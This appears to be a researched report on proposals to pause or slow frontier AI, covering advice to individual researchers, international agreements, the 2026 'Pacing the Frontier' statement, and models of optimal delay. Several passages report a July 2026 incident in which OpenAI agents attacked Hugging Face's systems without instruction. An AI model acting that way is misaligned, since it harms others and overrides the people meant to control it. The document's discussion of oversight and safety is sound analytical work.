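# Pausing or slowing AI: informal advice to researchers and policy advice on an international pause

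## What pausing or slowing AI means, and who could do it

Proposals to pause or slow artificial intelligence (AI) concern the training of general-purpose models more capable than those already in use, which is a small part of the field. A pause stops that work for a set time or until some condition is met. A slowdown, which many people in the industry now call pacing, reduces the speed of progress without stopping it. Supporters mostly want time for safety research, law and public debate to catch up with the technology. Opponents often fear that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on.

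The debate is about both what an individual researcher who worries about the pace of AI should do with their career and what governments should agree to do together about that pace. Advice to the researcher is informal. It binds nobody and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Policy advice to governments concerns rules that would bind many companies or countries and so change how they behave.

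### What frontier AI companies do

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. To train a model, a company runs enormous quantities of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights). People in the field call this computation "compute". Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

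Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to keep those systems under human control and hard to misuse. Anthropic's essay gives an example of its own Claude models doing each kind of work. Staff give every new model some code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic points out that the size of the gain depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. Speeding up training code is still capabilities work, because faster code generally lets a company get more out of the same chips.

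The safety example is about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more able than themselves. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

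The two kinds of research overlap. Safety researchers need capable models to study, and an agent that can run safety experiments can probably also run capabilities experiments. This is why the definition refers to a main effect.

Both examples also bear on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic's essay reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and in June the company wrote of that stage, "We are not there yet". By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, but people still set the goals. Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that critics doubted the strict version was close. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,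 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. He was using the term more loosely, for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. Both Amodei and Anthropic tend to add "full" when they mean the strict sense. Under full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects the supply of compute to determine how fast AI progresses, with people playing a much smaller part.

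### The forms a slowdown can take

The best-known proposal is for a fixed-term pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Other AI research, and products already on the market, could continue. The letter did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the compute used in a training run, since most researchers regard compute as a good proxy for power.

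A six-month pause may have been too short to stop anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarizes a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, reports that no participant would defend the letter's plan as written. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Some participants preferred to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers could make better use of the time because they would have better models to work on.

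A threshold pause builds that timing into a rule. Development continues until tests show a stated level of danger, then stops until the developer has adequate safeguards. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for such pauses, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had such a rule from 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the matching safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing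 ahead".

Sixteen companies made a wider promise of the same type at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced that the companies, including OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate, so it largely decides when its promise applies.

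Under a lasting ban, development stays forbidden until somebody shows that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a reposted copy of the launch release that includes Russell's comment, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble uses "essentially all" instead of "most". A system could meet one definition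 well before the other, which matters for anyone drafting a law. The statement also has no compute limit or other measure to determine which training runs the ban would cover.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 is the clearest call for lower speed. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A slowdown is harder to check than a halt, because an inspector can in principle see whether a training run is happening, but can only judge whether progress has slowed by estimating how fast it would otherwise have gone.

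### What a person, a company, a country and the world can stop

An individual can stop their own work and may persuade colleagues or the public, but cannot make anyone else stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had about 26,000 staff, according to LinkedIn figures from July 2026 that thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Headcount is a crude guide to influence, since a few senior researchers have far more of it than most of their colleagues.

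A company can immediately halt its own training runs and hold back its own models, but its rivals are free to continue. Anthropic concedes in its June essay that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

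A government can regulate every company on its territory and hamper foreign ones by refusing to export chips to them. Governments already use some of this power. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend models for weeks in 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In 2023, Future of Life Institute executive director Anthony Aguirre pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow the release of AI. Both cases concern access to finished models, whereas a pause in training would need rules that cover the data centres where companies build new ones.

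A government cannot stop development abroad on its own, so its country's lead limits how long it can pause without falling behind. Astral Codex Ten gives the example that if the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for just under two years. Amodei says the actual US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

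Only an agreement that covers every country with a leading developer could halt all frontier AI development. Anthropic's conditions for such an agreement are that well-resourced labs in several countries stop under the same terms, that each can verify the others have stopped, and that the parties settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The agreement would also weaken over time, because better chips and more efficient training methods would gradually make it possible to train dangerous systems on smaller computers. The United States took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not by itself stop any training.

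### From the 2023 letter to the events of 2026

The institute's staff wrote the letter of 22 March 2023 in consultation with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other experts. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and the number of signatures eventually reached 31,810. The text leaked before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

No company paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), written six months after the letter, credited it with making it respectable to voice deep fears about AI. It also reported that Aguirre was already speaking of "slowing down", whereas the letter had asked for a halt. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories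 of exaggerating what the models could do.

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Aguirre also listed a "flurry of regulatory activity": an executive order requiring US developers to share safety test results with the government, the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. None of the three measures required a company to stop training a model.

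The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. In a US poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure doesn't establish that, since a person can reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence.

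The pace of events picked up in the second half of 2026:

- July: a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any instruction to do so. Amodei later gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down.
- 28 July: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.
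- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about unsafe development, as MPR News reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).
- 30 November: Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model, the subject of Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

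## How advice to a researcher differs from advice to governments

Someone informally advising a researcher treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and asks only what changes if the researcher stays, leaves or moves to a different job. A policy adviser can't do this, because rules are meant to change what people do.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 50 equally good applicants. If one researcher resigns, the company hires an applicant and finishes its new model at almost the same time. If a law forbids every company to train such a model for a year, the company finishes about a year later. An adviser could correctly tell the researcher that resigning will not slow AI down and the government that the law will. Whether a year's delay would do any good matters to both of them.

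| | Advice to a researcher | Advice to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | One person who works on AI or might do so | Legislators, ministers and treaty negotiators |
| Their options | Take a job, stay, leave, change projects or speak out | Pass laws, restrict chip exports, fund inspections, sign or refuse an agreement |
| What the adviser holds fixed | The behaviour of everyone else | The state of the technology and the interests of the parties, but not their behaviour |
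| Knowledge the adviser needs | The person's skills and alternatives, what the team does, who would take over | How companies and rival states would respond, and how to catch cheating |
| Who pays for a mistake | Mainly the researcher, in money and career | Everyone the rule affects, including people who never agreed to it |
| How easily the adviser's client can reverse course | Quickly, though lost pay and opportunities may not come back | Slowly, through repeal or renegotiation, and rivals may have gained ground by then |

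Advising a researcher and advising a government require different knowledge. A researcher may know exactly who could take over their work but have no idea whether a foreign government would keep an agreement. Advice on an international pause depends on the second question, but working out whether a company could replace one engineer does not. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who wants an agreement that includes China, had to guess whether China would comply. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) argued that China's leading AI companies currently publish their models' weights, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. This is only partly reassuring, since a company could keep publishing older models while secretly training a new one.

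A company's promise about its own conduct falls between the researcher and government cases. Anthropic's pledge to pause covered thousands of employees, but the company could drop it in February 2026 without asking anyone else.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so his job was capabilities research. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, but he did not accuse either of faking it. He also argued that researchers who see the danger carry on because they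 expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and he thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build these systems.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes the part of the post that Coxon addressed to other researchers. He urged them to think about what the next few years would feel like, and asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". A researcher could follow this advice by staying and pressing managers for better safeguards, since Coxon did not tell them to resign.

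Coxon bore the financial cost of his own decision. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, as he explained in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The company was preparing to sell stock to the public at the time. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He kept his equity in OpenAI, however, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

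Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend) at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger shared the fear but stayed in his job, which shows that fear of AI doesn't decide the career question by itself.

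Critics mostly complained about what Coxon had left out. Forlini objected that he proposed no legislation, named no leaders who should step down and gave no examples of executives ignoring warning signs. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company and so was not blowing the whistle on them.

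It is fair to criticize either kind of advice for lacking evidence. Coxon himself told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried a company under pressure would cut corners in future. Criticizing an appeal to researchers for lacking a bill is less fair, because researchers cannot pass one. That criticism is stronger when applied to the media tour that followed, because most of its audience did not work at an AI company and could do little with the advice.

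On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his call for pacing, Coxon welcomed it as a big step towards "some sort of slowdown between the people building the different AIs" in the interview covered by ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). That goal leaves open who would set the terms and who would check that the companies kept them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

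On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the same companies asked the United States government in a statement to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By automated AI development they meant the use of AI to do AI research. They were worried that capabilities might soon grow faster than people could understand or control them, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

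The employees asked for tools but did not say when anyone should use them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that it was not a call to change the pace of development now. The signatories also made no promises about their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed because he thought it prudent to have the ability to slow down, and a slowdown would restrict the sort of work his team does. Coxon and Hubinger also signed.

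akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list of signatories and their comments as they stood on the first day. Of 1,134 people, 267 had signed anonymously. The comments show how little agreement there was beyond the request itself:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could easily do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.
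- Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI "into a few hands".
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving effort into safety research, with no drop in the pace of research overall.

A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone wants a slowdown today. Sawyer's and Drago's worries also illustrate whom a policy mistake can harm. If a badly designed agreement concentrated power, it would hurt people who had no part in drafting it.

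The employers were involved too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also endorsed the statement. Some critics suspected that the statement was a bid for rules that would suit the big companies. O'Callahan, who signed, replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He may well be right about them, but their sincerity doesn't show what their employers wanted.

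Within a week, Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, backed the request in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and went further than the employees by calling for mandatory rules for AI. The government could do everything the signatories asked without any of them changing jobs, and researchers could do what Coxon asked without waiting for a law.

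### When advice to one person reaches every researcher

Coxon's appeal is a borderline case. It is informal advice because he asked each reader to think about their own work, but he published it, so researchers at every company could read it on the same day.

In the invented company with 1,000 researchers and 50 applicants, an adviser who privately persuades one person to resign changes almost nothing. If the adviser publishes the same advice and 60 people resign, the applicants fill 50 of the posts and 10 stay empty. The advice then slows the company down, even though each resignation alone would have made no difference. The shortage starts sooner if rival companies are also losing staff and hiring from the same applicants.

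Someone who advises a researcher in private is responsible for the effect on one career, but someone who publishes advice has to consider everybody who might act on it. Published advice can therefore be accurate for each reader and still work against the adviser's aims. "Stay, because the company would replace you" is accurate for any one of the 60, so long as the others stay. But an adviser who wanted to slow the company down would be foolish to publish it, because if all 60 believed it, the company would keep 10 people it could not have replaced. Coxon was attacking this sort of reasoning when he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

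It is uncertain how many people would have to act, but the July statement gives an idea of how many might listen. thezvi reports that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed it by the evening of 28 July. A company would certainly notice if it lost a tenth of its staff at once. But signing a statement that your employer supports is much easier than giving up your job, so an appeal to resign would presumably persuade far fewer people. The size of Coxon's audience is not much of a guide either, because very few of the more than 150 million views his post had by 10 September can have come from people who work at frontier companies.

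Publication also lets researchers know what others think. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people in the United States, China and the labs could all see that the others wanted to slow down too.

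A researcher can decide not to work on a training run if 100 colleagues also refuse. Informal advice treats other people's behaviour as fixed, but this researcher does not. Published advice begins to work like a policy when researchers make their decisions depend on each other's in this way, or earlier if so many people follow it independently that the company cannot replace them.

Advice to a researcher cannot bind people who disagree with it. The researchers most likely to resign are the most worried ones, and their colleagues can carry on without them, whereas a law would apply to both groups. Published advice is also harder to take back than private advice. Coxon told ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response", but once his post had spread he could not have limited it to the people he had in mind.

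The disclaimers people attached to their views in these cases made clear that their employers did not necessarily agree. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave his thoughts on safety-minded people working at frontier companies and said that he was speaking only for himself. Stephanie Chan of Google signed the July statement "in a personal capacity". These disclaimers left them free to comment on policy, as Chan did in the same comment. An author who wanted to keep advice to a researcher informal could instead try stating that it is meant only for individuals and is no guide to policy.

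Joshua Achiam of OpenAI came closer to declining. He signed, but wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing for the government to learn to pace. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, supported building the tools but treated using them as a separate decision that would need rigorous evidence and broad international consensus. Both limited their policy advice because of what they did not know. Someone who advises only individuals could give the same reason for not advising governments, since judging one job takes much less knowledge than designing a treaty.

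### The four combinations

A person can consistently work at a frontier AI company and support an international pause, or refuse to work at one and oppose a pause. Whether to work at such a company and whether to support a pause are logically independent questions if someone could hold any of the four combinations of answers without contradiction. People's actual statements help to show this, but many people speak of a slowdown and might not accept a full pause. A person's job also shows what they chose for themselves, which may differ from what they would advise others to do.

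Several people who work at frontier companies want international restraint. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor would stop unilaterally and that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Their jobs are consistent with their views, because neither of them could bring about a negotiated slowdown by resigning.

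Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the clearest example for a pause in the strict sense. In a comment under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he wrote that "the world would pause AI development if it were all up to me". He has since joined Anthropic. The words "if it were all up to me" matter because someone could want the whole world to stop and still advise a government against a treaty that other countries would break.

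Amodei runs a frontier company and opposes a pause, although he supports legal speed limits. The theory behind trying to build powerful AI first is that a careful company has the best chance of doing it safely, because no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the July statement and wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

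Coxon left the industry and wants a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit outside the frontier companies, goes further. He criticised the July statement as too soft and thought it should have said that society may need "the option to stop" before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

The remaining combination, staying out of the frontier companies and opposing an international pause, is coherent. A person might refuse as a matter of conscience to help build dangerous systems, and also share Drago's fear that a pause would leave control of AI with a few powerful actors. Mowshowitz is a partial example. He writes about AI from outside the companies, and until the Hugging Face attack in July he opposed forcing all of them to slow down, because it was too early and the tools for doing so were poor. But he already supported making an individual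 company pause its frontier training if it failed safety requirements, and he did not present his own career as a decision to stay away. After the attack he wrote that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe problems with its models, though he still expected a well-run slowdown across the industry to require solving many hard problems first.

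## Whether delay lowers the risk

Advice to leave capabilities research and advice to agree on an international pause usually share an assumption, which is that slower AI progress is safer. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Unless somebody slows them down, companies will soon build AI systems that could do catastrophic harm.
2. Safety researchers and public institutions will not be ready for those systems in time.
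3. A delay would give them more time, and they would use it.

All three could be true and a delay could still be a mistake, if people lost more from it than they gained. Most objections are about how people would use the time or what they would give up to get it.

### The argument for delay

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a common argument that dangerous systems are coming. Once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, superintelligence may soon follow, because AI will contribute to its own progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that sincere disputes about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to advance. Someone who expects slow progress can accept the rest of the argument without seeing any urgency.

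The argument that people need more time is partly technical and partly institutional. On the technical side, Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if developers at some stage lack the time to make sure the next systems won't destroy humanity, they will fail. This holds even if AI does most of the safety research, since AIs doing research also need time. On the institutional side, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares governments to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models have gone from struggling to write one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. The July 2026 statement by AI company employees, quoted in Reece (2026), says that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks".

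The easiest premise to overlook is that people would use the extra time for safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of a single AI company with two sources of risk. Every month of running a powerful model carries some risk, and so does every step up to a more powerful one. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months. Without safety research in the meantime to reduce both risks, the risk from the steps would stay the same and the risk from running the models would grow.

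Gan's numerical scenario covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. It starts from the AI Futures Project's guess of a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the risk to about 1% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. The company then has at most 30 months for its safety research to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If the company puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule would let the regulator keep both promises. Otherwise, the company can do only safety research at first and then follow its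 original development path after a delay, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 8%.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the 75% and the 8% are only illustrations, but they show why the design of a pause matters. For example, one option the AI Futures Project lists is a pause in which all compute goes to serving customers, which would provide more time but no safety research.

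### Whether safety research needs more advanced models

A pause could stop safety researchers from getting the models they most need to study. Participants in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarized were already raising this objection when GPT-4 was the newest model. If dangerous systems will behave differently from today's, research on today's may not transfer to them. Better models can also do more of the research themselves, a claim that gets some support from the success of Claude agents in Anthropic's safety experiment.

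The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers can already study models that work for long periods as agents and do real research, and they could keep doing so during a pause on training new models. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of a pause should be to allow safety research on actual AI systems, including research done by AI models.

People can also raise this objection at any date, because the next model will always be more useful to study than the current one, so it needs a stopping point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes pausing once AGI exists but before anyone has deployed it widely. Researchers could then examine the real system in a controlled setting and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, then diminishing returns.

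### Overhang

Chips and better training methods may accumulate during a pause, creating an "overhang" of unused potential that makes AI advance suddenly when the pause ends. Gan assumes that a company's compute quadruples in a year. If the company spends that year on safety research and then puts the usual half of its compute back into capabilities research, it would have four times as much compute for capabilities research as it had a year earlier. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, this research would go twice as fast from the same starting point.

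In Gan's model, the company can instead repeat its original path a year late, using one eighth of its compute rather than half, and put the rest into safety research or serving customers. The growth in compute produces a jump only if the rules let the company use all of it at once, so a pause needs rules about how it ends.

Better methods are harder to control than compute. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do it in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow the improvement in methods, because researchers need compute to test new ones, but AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith suggests tightening the limits on compute as methods improve.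 He thinks a large coalition of countries could use this approach to hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful about decades.

Most of these chips and methods would arrive even without a pause, but a pause could make them all take effect at once, before society has had any experience with the intermediate systems.

### Pauses that do not end

Matthew Barnett made an early and detailed case against a long pause in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Some past moratoriums have been brief, such as the one on recombinant DNA research that scientists adopted in 1974 and soon lifted. But Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months, became part of a plan to close every plant.

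Barnett gave two reasons why an AI pause might follow the German example. If people worry that an AI could hide its intentions, nobody can prove that a new system is safe. A longer pause also creates a bigger overhang, which makes lifting the pause more frightening. Meanwhile, people would go without the wealth and medical progress that AI might bring. Keeping the pause in place for decades might take a global police state, because training would keep getting cheaper. Barnett reckoned that human-level AI might eventually need only about $1 million of computation at 2023 prices.

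One reply is that governments could also restrict chip improvements and AI research, which is intrusive but much less so than watching everybody. Another is that the agreement could include an expiry date or a condition for lifting the pause. A long pause would also be hard to enforce, which makes a permanent one less likely, although governments could do a lot of damage trying to enforce it.

No government has since halted the training of frontier models, so Barnett's prediction is untested. The demands have moved in the direction he expected. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, whereas the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban with no fixed end. Barnett also wrote that the arguments for catastrophe lacked firm evidence from the behaviour of real AI systems. That claim has held up poorly, because the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence of that sort.

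### Bostrom's model of the best delay

Barnett described the harm of waiting in general terms. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) tries to calculate it. The paper compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting makes the surgery safer, but some patients die before it happens. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing.

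The basic model counts only the years of life of people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the only options are launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

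The timing version lets safety research cut the risk by a fixed percentage every year. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points. The cost is that 2.5% of people die during the year, half of whom a successful launch would have saved, so waiting loses 1.25 points and is clearly worth it. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the two are equal when the risk reaches about 19%. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

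(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and λ is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). If the risk is already lower than this, waiting costs more life than it saves.

Some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
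|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and falls slowly or moderately. Very productive safety research lowers the risk quickly, which leaves no reason to wait longer, while waiting achieves little if the research is very unproductive.

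The results depend on how people value the future. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best plan is to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the best plan is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

A more elaborate version adds the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects when AGI arrives. In one scenario, AGI is five years away by default, and safety research until then cuts the risk by only 5% a year. If the initial risk is 50%, the best plan would be to build AGI at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan contradicts the usual assumption behind both kinds of advice, because capabilities research would do good until AGI arrived and slowing down would help only afterwards. But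 if the initial risk is 80%, the best plan is to let AGI arrive on its normal schedule and then wait 2.2 years before deploying it.

Bostrom does not use these numbers to recommend a policy. He also lists ways a real pause could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military.

### Replies to Bostrom

The most common complaint is that the model gives no weight to the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, habryka argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. He presents counting only existing people as one view that deserves consideration alongside others, not as the correct one.

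Existing people also want things other than long lives. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out in the same discussion that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

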